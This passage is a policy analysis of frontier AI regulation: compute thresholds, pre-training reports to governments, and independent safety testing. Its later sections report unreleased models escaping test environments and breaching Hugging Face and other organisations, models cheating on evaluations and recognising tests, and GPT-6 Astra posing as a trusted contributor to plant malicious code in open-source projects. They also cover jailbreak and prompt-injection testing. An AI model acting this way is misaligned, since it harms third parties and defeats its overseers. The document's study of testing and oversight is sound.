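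A threshold that is easy to change may still not be updated promptly. Bertuzzi (2025), a reporter for the regulatory news service MLex, wrote that France and Germany were pressing for a higher European threshold to ease the burden on local firms, and that experts including Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. A review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April the Commission had still not committed to a change. The July text keeps the threshold at 10<sup>25</sup>.

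### How many models and companies are above each line

Outsiders can only estimate how many models exceed a compute threshold, because many developers do not publish their training compute. By about the middle of 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified 33 models at or above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, from 12 developers including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral in France, Huawei in China and the Saudi oil company Aramco. It could not rule out another 22 models, which were too close to that level or too poorly documented. Where Epoch AI inferred compute from a model's test scores, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is enough to put a model on the wrong side of a threshold.

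Only two of the 33 models, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, had an estimate above 10<sup>26</sup>. Grok-3's was 4.6×10<sup>26</sup>, and Epoch AI labelled Claude Opus 4's speculative. The other 23 models with a numerical estimate fell between the European and American thresholds. Raising the European threshold to the American level would therefore have exempted those 23, including both of Mistral's models.

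Those counts are now well out of date, and the best guide to current numbers is a forecast. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10<sup>26</sup> by the start of 2027 (10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one) and over 200 by 2030. It counted a model and its refined versions as one. There should be far fewer companies than models, since each leading developer releases several.

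Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably cross the lower line within months. In August the Commission sent requests for information about systemic risk to more than 30 providers of general-purpose models, according to a legal commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu (2026). These providers may not all have a model above the line, but the figure gives an idea of how many companies European officials think they must watch. Article 52 of the Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

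A regulator that can read notices from thirty companies may struggle to test all their models, so a threshold that suits a reporting duty can be too low for a rule that models must pass tests before release.

### What a compute threshold misses

The academic argument over compute thresholds took shape in 2024. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is unstable, and that a threshold ignores what people can get a model to do after training. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defended compute as an initial filter that picks out models for closer review with little effort. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Hooker's critique is strong against treating compute as a measure of danger, which Heim and Koessler did not do. But later developments have made it harder for a compute filter to catch the models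 that matter, and regulators may never examine the ones it misses.

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability. If they cut it to a third each year, an ability that took 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take 10<sup>25</sup> about two years later. Meanwhile, the largest training runs keep growing, by a factor of 4.6 a year in Epoch AI's median projection, or tenfold in about 18 months. A fixed compute threshold would therefore cover more and more models that are ordinary by current standards, while missing newer models that match an older frontier model but used too little compute to reach the threshold.

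Raising the compute threshold solves the first problem but worsens the second. Whether that is acceptable depends on how well defenders use the time before cheap imitations appear. Heim and Koessler considered "effective compute", which adjusts the count for better algorithms, but a regulator would have to measure algorithmic progress, which is hard because developers keep many of their best methods secret.

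The EU and California both count the compute used for refinement towards the total, but refinement can greatly improve a model with very little compute. A developer that has used 9×10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and spends another 10<sup>23</sup> on refinement stays below the EU threshold however much the model improves. The rule for companies that refine someone else's model has the same weakness. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, such a company normally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 200-billion-parameter model above, that is 6×10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, far more than a company would need to make the model much better at one dangerous task.

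Models can also gain ability by computing for longer when they answer. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, identified this as a way to build a powerful model below a threshold, along with fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing ones and expanding a trained model. In a hypothetical example from Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), an ability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training when a model answers in one pass might take only 10<sup>24</sup> if the model can try many times or reason at length. Neither the EU Act nor the revoked American order attached any duty to computation at the time of use. Ansari concludes that training compute remains useful as a first screen but is inadequate alone.

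Regulators could instead monitor how models are used. Ansari assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict use, and found that 15 already had a technical basis in commercial products. These methods work mainly when the company running the model cooperates. Monitoring individual queries also intrudes on users' privacy, which counting training runs does not. Because these methods start only once people are using the model, they could supplement a report before training but not replace it.

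The counting rules have a gap for distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. Suppose the trillion-parameter model from the second example generates 1 trillion tokens, and a developer trains a 20-billion-parameter model on them. Generating the text takes about 2×10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and training the small model about 1.2×10<sup>23</sup>. The total is roughly a fifth of the European threshold, because the 1.2×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP used to train the large model does not count. The small model will rarely match the large one on all tasks, but it may come close on the skills its developer selected.

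A legislature can write a separate rule for distilled models. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, before amendments brought it closer to California's law, also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. Such a rule covers a company that distils its own flagship model, but it is less effective against a foreign rival that copies a model's answers without permission and does not intend to report it.

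These gaps matter least for the largest developers' flagship models. Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was trained with 46 times the compute of the European threshold and would have exceeded it under any counting rule. Compute thresholds still reliably identify the companies at the frontier, but they are much less reliable for those companies' smaller models and for competitors a year or two behind.

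### Ability, money or the company as the trigger

An alternative to a compute threshold is to regulate models by what they can do. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already do this in their own safety frameworks, which require the company to strengthen its security and its controls on use when a model reaches a defined level of ability. A capability trigger covers efficient, distilled or heavily refined models that a compute threshold would miss, and it exempts large models that turn out to be harmless.

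Capability triggers cannot work before training, because there is nothing to test. A developer can forecast a model's scores from smaller runs, and the European Commission accepts such forecasts from companies that seek an exemption. But dangerous abilities can appear without warning, as Anderljung and colleagues argued in 2023, so a forecast is a poor reason to leave a very large run unreported. Capability triggers can work during training, when developers can test saved copies, and they are best suited to decisions about internal use and release. Even then, the test results may be unreliable, because a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

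Some definitions measure a model's ability relative to other models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts a system as frontier AI if its performance on a broad set of benchmarks is at most a year behind the best. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, asks whether a model outperforms everything that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A relative definition never needs updating and keeps the group of covered companies small. But a model is no longer covered once enough rivals have overtaken it, even though it is no safer than before.

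Training cost is easier to measure, and developers budget for it in advance, so a cost trigger can work before training. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, used a threshold of $100 million. But cost depends on prices as well as on the model. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. That run would cost about $139 million at $2 per chip-hour, which is above the threshold, but only about $69 million at $1. Developers that own their chips would also have some freedom in deciding what a chip-hour costs.

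Revenue is also known before training, since it comes from last year's accounts, and a revenue test protects small businesses better than any other. But sales have little to do with danger. A laboratory could raise billions from investors and train a frontier model without selling anything. Anthropic's proposal could still cover that laboratory through its alternative test of research spending, but California's test would leave it with only the lighter duties.

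A threshold based on research spending would allow a larger change, which is to regulate the company instead of the model. Once a developer's revenue or research spending exceeded a set level, the law would cover all its frontier work, including how it secures model weights, contains tests and uses unreleased models. Nobody would have to decide whether a refined version is a new model or how much compute went into it. The duties would also apply before any particular training run began, because they would attach to the company.

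The summer's incidents strengthen the case for laws that bind the company. The EU Act's definition of general-purpose models excludes those used for research and development before they reach the market. The commentary on Huxiu argues that this makes it unclear whether the Act's safety duties covered the unreleased OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face. The Commission takes a broader view, in which a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. A law that binds the company avoids this question. Illinois has moved partly in this direction, since its act regulates development as well as deployment, according to the same commentary.

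Regulating companies has its own drawbacks. Google and Meta would cross any spending threshold, but they also make many narrow models that pose no threat, so lawmakers would still have to specify which of their activities the duties cover. A duty to test models before release also requires a rule for choosing which models to test. Once a model's abilities can be measured, they are the better basis for that choice.

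A company test could also miss a well-funded newcomer that reserves enough chips for a frontier run before it has any revenue or a full year of research spending. Training compute is the only measure that would bring such a company under the law before the run begins, which is a good reason to keep a compute threshold even in a regime that mainly regulates companies.

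## What developers would report before training

Before a frontier training run starts, the developer approves a budget, reserves chips and chooses a date. A report before training gives the government part of that plan while the developer can still change it. Until 2023, American developers had no duty to file one, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that US officials usually learned of a new model when the company announced it publicly. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) described a growing consensus among experts that developers should share safety information with trusted people in government and industry, but which information they should share still had to be decided.

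### What the report would contain

In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, lists eight items that a company could report before a training run. He started from a promise that sixteen companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024 to assess risks before and during training, and to share with trusted bodies, such as their home governments, details that they could not safely publish. Belfield was describing voluntary disclosure, but a legislature could make the same list compulsory.

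| What the developer reports | What a government could do with it | What is sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates | Have testers ready; warn police, schools and cyber defenders | Rivals could change their own release plans |
| Expected training compute | See whether the run will cross a legal threshold; estimate the model's ability | Costs and likely performance |
| Description of the training data | Look for biological data that could give the model dangerous skills; check for protection against tampering | Trade secrets; possible evidence for copyright lawsuits |
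| Predicted abilities and risk level | Prepare for a dangerous ability; compare the forecast with the result | Likely performance |
| Plan for monitoring the model during training | Judge whether the company would notice a surprise | Weak points that an attacker could use |
| Location, owner, power source and capacity of the computing cluster | Detect undeclared runs; assess threats to the site | Costs; a target for attackers |
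| Physical, personnel and computer security | Judge whether thieves could take the weights; offer help | Weak points again, in much more detail |
| Who will test the model, with what resources and for how long | Question a thin testing plan early; prepare the testers | Very little |

The dates are mainly useful to testers, who need staff and computers ready when training ends. Belfield thinks advance notice could speed up the evaluation. He also sees a case for publishing the dates, so that schools and job centres can prepare. But a company that learns its rival will finish in October may rush its own model out in September, so a government worried about racing has a good reason to keep the dates confidential.

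Several of the items can serve as checks on one another. Suppose a developer reports the run from the earlier example, with 100,000 chips working for 90 days, or about 3.1×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. It also reports a data set of 50 trillion tokens. For a dense model, the formula for training compute then gives

parameters ≈ 3.1×10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (6 × 5×10<sup>13</sup>) ≈ 1 trillion.

If the company says the model will have only 200 billion parameters, training it on that data would take about 6×10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a fifth of what the cluster could do in the time. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a large budget for refinement, or the company may be planning a second model that it has not mentioned. Belfield thinks the figures are more credible when they agree, and that a mismatch should prompt questions. Companies guard these numbers because a competitor could use the same arithmetic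 to work out roughly how big the model was and what it cost.

Training data is harder to ask about because companies treat their data sets as trade secrets. Belfield also notes the allegation that openness could expose copyrighted material that they had scraped. But an agency worried about biological weapons can ask how much of the data consists of genetic sequences without asking for a list of books. It can also ask what the company did to keep out "poisoned" data, which an attacker plants to make the model misbehave. Vaguer questions would let the company decide how much to withhold. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) recommends this kind of precision for reporting duties in general, because companies' concern for their intellectual property may conflict with the public interest.

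Belfield is less worried about revealing where a cluster is. He argues that a site drawing a gigawatt of power makes economic sense only for frontier training, and that satellite images already show the gas turbines or power lines that feed it. The first claim is weaker if the owner also uses the site to serve customers, since an observer then cannot tell when a training run is under way. Disclosing security measures needs more care. The research organisation RAND has defined five levels of protection for model weights. Belfield suggests that a company could say publicly that its security meets its commitments, while telling the government which level it has reached and how.

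The last item, the testing plan, may offer the most benefit for the least risk. Companies usually name their testers in the system card, so naming them earlier reveals little. If the plan gives outside evaluators only five days, or includes none, officials can object months before release, while the company still has time to change it. They can also check afterwards whether the company followed the plan.

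### The American order and its quarterly reports

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, made such reports compulsory under the Defense Production Act, which lets a president demand information from industry for national defence. Biden directed the commerce secretary to require developers of very capable models to report their planned training, the security around it, who held the weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

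In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent procedure in the Federal Register (2024):

1. On the 15th of January, April, July and October, a company would e-mail the bureau if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations or planned one within six months. The same went for clusters with a theoretical peak above 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, which is a little over 100,000 chips at 1,000 trillion operations each.
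2. The bureau would send the company detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them.
3. The company would have 14 days to complete an incomplete filing and seven days to clarify an answer.
4. A company that had reported once would have to keep writing each quarter, if only to say that it had nothing to report. It could stop after seven such quarters in a row.

Like Belfield's list, the proposal covered planned training, security and clusters. It did not specifically ask for a forecast of abilities or the names of future testers, though it left the bureau free to add questions. Its stated purposes also differed from those of a safety regulator. Because the Defense Production Act concerns industrial capacity, the bureau said it needed to know whether defence contractors would have reliable models to use, and whether the government should stimulate the development of such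 models. It also wanted warning of dangerous abilities that foreign adversaries might exploit.

The bureau expected the paperwork to take 5,000 hours a year in total, and thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. With 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one employee's time. The bureau wanted the rule, so its estimate may be too low. But even if the paperwork took ten times as long and each hour cost $200, the whole industry would pay $10 million a year, a small fraction of the cost of developing one leading model. This supports Belfield's view that the burden would be small.

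The bureau did collect some reports through a mandatory survey, which it issued on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The proposal mentions the survey but doesn't describe the companies' answers or what officials did with them. The Defense Production Act forbids disclosure of such answers unless the president finds that secrecy would harm national defence, so outsiders cannot tell whether the survey changed any decisions. The survey probably concerned plans more than finished models, since the bureau wrote that its compute threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use" at the time.

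The quarterly reporting system never began operating. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, as *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) records. The duty had lasted less than fifteen months. Another president could end it easily because Congress had never made it law.

### The European notice

The European Union's version is a statutory duty, but it requires much less. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after its model meets the compute threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met". The second trigger exists because training requires advance planning, according to the Act's *Recital 112*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the Commission's guidance extends the duty into the planning phase.

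The notice must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, this information is the estimated compute and the method used to estimate it. Only one of Belfield's eight items is certain to appear in the notice.

The Commission gets much of the rest later, through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide that developers can sign to show they comply with the Act. Sidley's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the Code's chapter on safety and security applies only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. Those that sign give the Commission's AI Office their safety framework and, before a model goes on the market, a report on its risks. This report is far more informative than the notice, but it can arrive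 after training ends.

The duty to notify took effect on 2 August 2025. The Commission could not enforce it for the first year, and the AI Office worked closely with developers to help them comply, as EUbusiness reported. Mätzler calls that year's supervision "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, though he is a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies. The Commission does not appear to have published a count of the notices it received, or the list of models that the Act requires it to publish.

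Indirect evidence suggests that the AI Office knew which developers had systemic-risk models. According to Mätzler, those developers received additional questions when the Office sent out its requests for information on 24 August 2026. The notices are the obvious source for identifying them, but public estimates of training compute would have worked nearly as well for the best-known models.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in October that the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Belfield's list includes the first two. A fuller notice would have given the AI Office a description of each company's arrangements a year earlier, before some of those arrangements failed in the summer.

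### One training run under both regimes

The American and European duties never applied at the same time, but they would have if the Commerce proposal had taken effect. In a hypothetical example, an American developer with European customers plans the run described above, which will use 3.1×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP over 90 days. At about 3.5×10<sup>24</sup> operations a day, the run would pass the European threshold on its third day and the American one on its twenty-ninth.

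| Date in 2027 | The run | What the developer files |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Managers commit the chips | |
| 15 March | | EU notice due, with the compute estimate and method |
| 15 April | | First US notice, covering plans up to 15 October |
| 31 May | | Answers to US questions due, if the bureau asked on 1 May |
| 1 July | Training starts | |
| 3 July | Passes 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | |
| 15 July | | Second US notice |
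| 29 July | Passes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | |
| 28 September | General phase ends; refinement continues | |
| 15 October | | Third US notice |
| 1 November | Release in both markets | EU risk report due before this date, if the developer signed the Code |
| 19 November | | Answers on test results due, if the bureau asked on 20 October |

The company notifies the EU of the training run first, by 15 March, but reports little more than the run's size. It notifies the US government a month later and, by the end of May, reports how it will protect the cluster and the model weights. That is a month before training starts.

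The European notice date depends on when the company "knew" its model would cross the threshold. This developer plans to use 31 times the threshold, so it would struggle to claim that it was unsure in March. A developer that planned for 9×10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and decided midway to train for longer could file in good faith after training had begun. If every company could wait until its model crossed the threshold, the notice in this example would come on 17 July, four months later.

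The American schedule also has a weakness, a different one, because its deadlines don't depend on when training starts. If a company with an idle cluster decided on 16 April to start training the next day, its first notice would be due on 15 July, the last day of a 90-day run. Few companies could move that fast, but lawmakers could easily close the gap by using the European trigger, two weeks after the company commits to the run, and then asking the American questions.

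The bigger problem is that the bureau doesn't receive the answers about red-teaming until 19 November, nearly three weeks after the model's public release. A government that wants test results before release has to tie the deadline for reporting them to the release date, because a quarterly deadline will often fall after it.

### Harm before release

Models can do harm before release, which weakens the case for governments to wait for the finished product. In the summer of 2026, several unreleased or not yet approved models reached outside systems from their developers' own test environments. The most serious case was the intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls it the most severe activity of its kind that the company has found from its models, and attributes it mainly to a highly capable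 model reserved for internal research. Constantin reports that an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Huxiu reports that Meta's model Muse Spark also broke through to an outside system during an evaluation.

Training may have contributed to the OpenAI case. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI found evidence that it had inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour involved. In one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit parts of their environment. OpenAI says the models were trying to complete cybersecurity tests when they broke into Hugging Face's systems. That makes it unlikely that they set out to harm Hugging Face, but the company still suffered a breach.

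A release gate could not have stopped the Hugging Face intrusion. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI saw models escaping their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue. The intrusion followed in July, so the company had the crucial warning weeks in advance. Officials would not have learned of that warning from a pre-training report that gave only dates and compute.

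The monitoring plan, the fifth item on Belfield's list, could have made a difference. A plan might commit the company to halt an evaluation whenever a model leaves its environment, and a law could require the company to tell the government when that happens. The blogger Linch calls for similar duties in *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace*: outside auditors for all internal deployments, compulsory logs for untested models, and a report of every incident this large. The incidents are strong evidence for rules that apply before release, but they support continuous reporting and secure test environments much more than they support a single notice at the start.

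They are also relevant to the unsettled question of whether the EU Act covers research models that never reach the market, and so whether their developers must file a notice. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that models may fall under the Act without being released publicly, and that companies cannot assume unreleased models are exempt. The Commerce proposal would have avoided this dispute because it covered "any AI model training run" above its threshold, whatever the company planned to do with the model.

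Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's account of that report, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. It could do so because by then it had the legal power to demand answers.

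### Where a report before training falls short

Compute is a poor guide to what a model will be able to do. Researchers have found "scaling laws", regular relationships between the resources used in training and a model's average error, for example in predicting text. Developers cannot use these laws to predict when a model will become able to find flaws in software or plan an attack. Belfield accepts that perfect prediction is impossible, so his list includes a monitoring plan.

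Officials should therefore never treat a low forecast as proof that a run is safe. A forecast is still useful because it commits the company to a claim that can be proved wrong. If the company predicts that a model will be unable to break into a protected network, and a copy saved in the fifth week does so, the government learns about the danger and has reason to trust that company's next forecast less. This works only if the developer must test saved copies and report the results, because otherwise the government can't check the forecast.

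The second difficulty is that developers now refine their models almost continuously, so "before training" may not be a clear moment. The European notice rules handle this badly. According to the law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), anything the original developer does to a model after the large general phase, including refinement after release, counts as part of the same model's life and never creates a new one. The developer in the example could file its notice in March 2027 and keep improving the model for two years without filing another. Its other duties would continue, because they run from the start of the general phase through every later change, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. But officials would receive no new notice if the model became much more capable.

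The American proposal was better on this point because it defined training to include refinement and required quarterly updates. But three months is a long time for a model that its developer improves every week. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* suggests also requiring a report whenever a model shows an ability on a list that officials set in advance. The paper concerns a government-led project, but the idea suits private developers equally well, and it would catch sudden jumps in ability between quarterly reports.

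Reports can also leak. The Commerce proposal described the information as "extremely sensitive" and invited public comment on how to collect and store it, yet it required companies to announce their plans by e-mail. The legal ban on disclosure would have bound officials but would not have stopped a foreign intelligence service. A single agency that held the locations and security arrangements of every large American cluster would be an obvious target, because a thief could learn more from its files than from any one company's.

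Some items would be much more dangerous to leak than others, and a law can treat them differently. Dates and compute estimates lose most of their value to a spy once the model is public, but a description of how a company guards its weights stays dangerous as long as the company uses the same methods. Officials could inspect those methods at the company's premises and keep only their conclusions, so the most damaging document would never be stored on a government computer. Inspections would take more staff time than reading a form, but an agency could manage them because so few companies are above the thresholds.

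The last objection is that a government may receive a worrying report and have no power to act on it. The EU has partly addressed this. Since August 2026, the Commission has had powers including evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and fining developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commerce proposal only let the bureau collect information, not stop a training run that alarmed it.

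Advance notice of a model can be useful to a government even without the power to veto training. The government can send its cyber agency to help protect the cluster, give software companies time to repair flaws that the model might find, and reserve testers for the weeks when they will be needed. All of this requires a competent office to read the report. The American survey doesn't prove that this happens in practice, since nobody outside the government knows what officials did with the answers.

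Some researchers regard notice as a first step towards stronger requirements. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* outlines a path in which developers first notify the government, later submit a structured argument that the training run is acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear power stations do, and may eventually need approval, as rocket launches do. *Certified Safe* (2024) describes the approval stage in detail. Developers would file a "Training Authorization Application" with a full specification of the model's architecture and training data, and state exactly how many operations the training would use.

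An application like that requires much more of the government than Belfield's list does. Officials would have to judge from plans alone whether a model will be safe, and the unreliable forecasts that limit a simple notice would affect every decision to approve or refuse. A country that began with notices could at least compare several years of forecasts with the resulting models before deciding whether anyone could make that judgement well enough to base a licence on it.

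## How independent safety testing works and what it can show

A report before training gives officials a developer's forecast of what a model will be able to do, but only testing can establish whether the forecast was right. Developers do most safety evaluations themselves, though a few outside bodies now test frontier models too. They include AISI in Britain, CAISI in the United States, and private organisations such as Apollo Research, which looks for deception, and Irregular, which specialises in cybersecurity. These testers usually have strong evidence when they find a dangerous ability but much weaker evidence when they find nothing, which limits what a law can reasonably require of them.

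### From a feared harm to a published result

An evaluation begins with a threat model, which describes a feared harm and how an AI model might contribute to it. METR, a research group that tests models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The most common threat models were help with biological weapons, automated cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. The choice of threat models determines what testers can find. Meta's policy covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons but not automated AI research, so a tester who followed it would not have looked for that ability.

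The testers also need a threshold for what counts as dangerous. Nine of the twelve policies had one, usually stated in words instead of numbers. For biology, OpenAI asked whether a model gave novices "meaningful" help compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic asked whether a model could "significantly" help people with a basic technical background, and Google DeepMind compared the help a model gave with a world without generative AI. The same test result could cross one company's threshold but not another's, so a law that relied on the companies' own thresholds would hold them to different standards.

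Next, the testers need access to the model, and how much they get affects what they can learn.

| Access | What the tester can learn | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use (outputs only) | How the model responds to customers | What it could do for someone who got past its safeguards |
| A version without safeguards | How dangerous its underlying abilities are | Whether it performed as well as it could |
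| Visible reasoning (the notes a model writes before it answers) | Whether it noticed the test, and why it acted as it did | Anything it did not write down |
| Weights and internal signals | What further training would add, and sometimes what the notes leave out | Abilities that only later tools would bring out |

If a tester with ordinary access asks for help with a cyberattack and the model refuses, the tester learns that the safeguards worked on that request, but not what a thief could do with stolen weights. Limited access can also make it harder to compare models. When Apollo tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, it wanted to know whether the model recognised tests more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo had never had access to Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5 instead.

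Testers then try to draw out everything the model can do, a step known as elicitation. They give it tools, improve their instructions, let it try again and allow it more computing. Only seven of the twelve policies that METR compared included this step, yet the amount of computing can change the result a great deal. In April 2026 AISI let Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview process up to 100 million tokens in each attempt at a simulated attack. The model's performance was still improving at that limit, so a test with a lower limit would have understated what it could do.

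Software usually scores the attempts, but people also need to read the transcripts because scores can be too high or too low. In July AISI reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. If a model happens to find the answer file instead of breaking into the system, its score overstates its skill.

Finally, the testers compare the result with the threshold and report it, often through a summary in the developer's system card. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) argues that publishing results lets outsiders examine the methods and helps the science of evaluation mature. It adds that several developers already share many details with national institutes. But publication can come late. AISI's results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra appeared on 1 December, two weeks after the company published the model's system card, so hospitals and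 banks could not read about the model's hacking ability until it was on sale.

### The main kinds of test

Knowledge tests are the quickest kind of safety test. Evaluators ask a model hundreds of questions, score the answers automatically and may compare them with those of human experts. These tests take little enough effort to repeat on every saved copy of a model during training. But explaining a laboratory procedure is easier than carrying it out, so a high score is mainly a reason to investigate further. A very low score is more informative, because a model that gets the basics wrong is unlikely to guide a novice through the hard parts.

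Trials with novices give more direct evidence about the feared harm. Evaluators divide volunteers at random into two groups, give both groups a safe task that resembles part of the dangerous one, and let only one group use the model. The difference in their results is the model's "uplift". METR mentions that Anthropic ran trials of this kind on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The main difficulty is finding enough people. Suppose 3 of 20 volunteers succeed without the model and 6 of 20 succeed with it. Even if the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap that wide about a third of the time. To detect a real rise from 15% to 30% by the usual statistical standards, a trial would need about 120 people in each group. Few evaluators could recruit and supervise 240 volunteers in the days before a release.

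To test a model's hacking ability, evaluators can use a cyber range, which AISI describes as a simulated network of computers, services and weaknesses built by experts. The model has to find its own way from first access to a final goal, so the range tests planning and recovery from mistakes as well as knowledge of techniques. Because AISI runs the same range on several companies' models, it can make comparisons that no single developer could. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of these simulated attacks, and AISI's results suggested that recent gains in hacking ability were not confined to one family of models.

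Other tests check whether safeguards hold. Testers attack the model, either with jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's refusals) or with malicious instructions hidden in material that the model will read. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of hidden instructions in the company's own tests. But an attacker can keep trying, and if the attempts were independent, the model would have only about a 12% chance of resisting 1,000 in a row (0.9979<sup>1000</sup>). OpenAI therefore also runs jailbreak tests in which a model succeeds only if it withstands every attack in a series. Even these tests cover only the attacks testers have thought of, and in February AISI announced an automated technique that produces jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

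Tests of deception and rule-breaking measure what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. Evaluators create a situation in which the model could finish its task more easily by lying or exceeding its instructions, then count how often it does so. These results are the hardest to interpret because the model isn't trying to reach a goal that the evaluators have set.

### AISI's hacking tests of OpenAI's models

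The most striking recent results come from Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI left a weak route for models to find in earlier ranges, but Zero Energy has stronger security and no planted route, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI tested three OpenAI models on it with their cyber safeguards switched off. Constantin (2026) gives the times and costs in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

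| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models went beyond known techniques by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI concluded that the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's safety framework.

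The time allowed mattered as much as the test design. If AISI had stopped every run after 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra would have failed at least six of its 11 completed runs, and readers might have thought it a moderately capable hacker. The period from 10 to 13 November was long enough to test GPT-6.2 Astra only because AISI could run several attempts at once.

The tests also had limits, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes. A configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. Nobody was defending the network, and it was smaller than most companies' networks. The results therefore establish that both models can work out and complete a new attack on a well-secured network with no human help, but not that they could avoid detection in a real company or do lasting damage there. That is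 enough to justify strong safeguards, because a criminal could begin with a stolen password and many organisations have nobody watching their networks at night.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges that use real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. These results make it less likely that a quirk of one range explains the jump in ability.

CAISI has published less work that outsiders can examine this closely. CAISI and AISI have tested models together since 2024, when they evaluated OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. In July 2026 they reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was worse at hacking than the leading closed American models.

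### Testing for deception and rule-breaking

AISI also tested whether GPT-6 Astra would stay within its instructions. It gave the model difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the websites and tools, so Astra could not reach anything real. OpenAI's system card reports that in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%, Astra attacked open-source software projects outside the exercise. For instance, it invented identities and made helpful contributions to win developers' trust before submitting malicious code.

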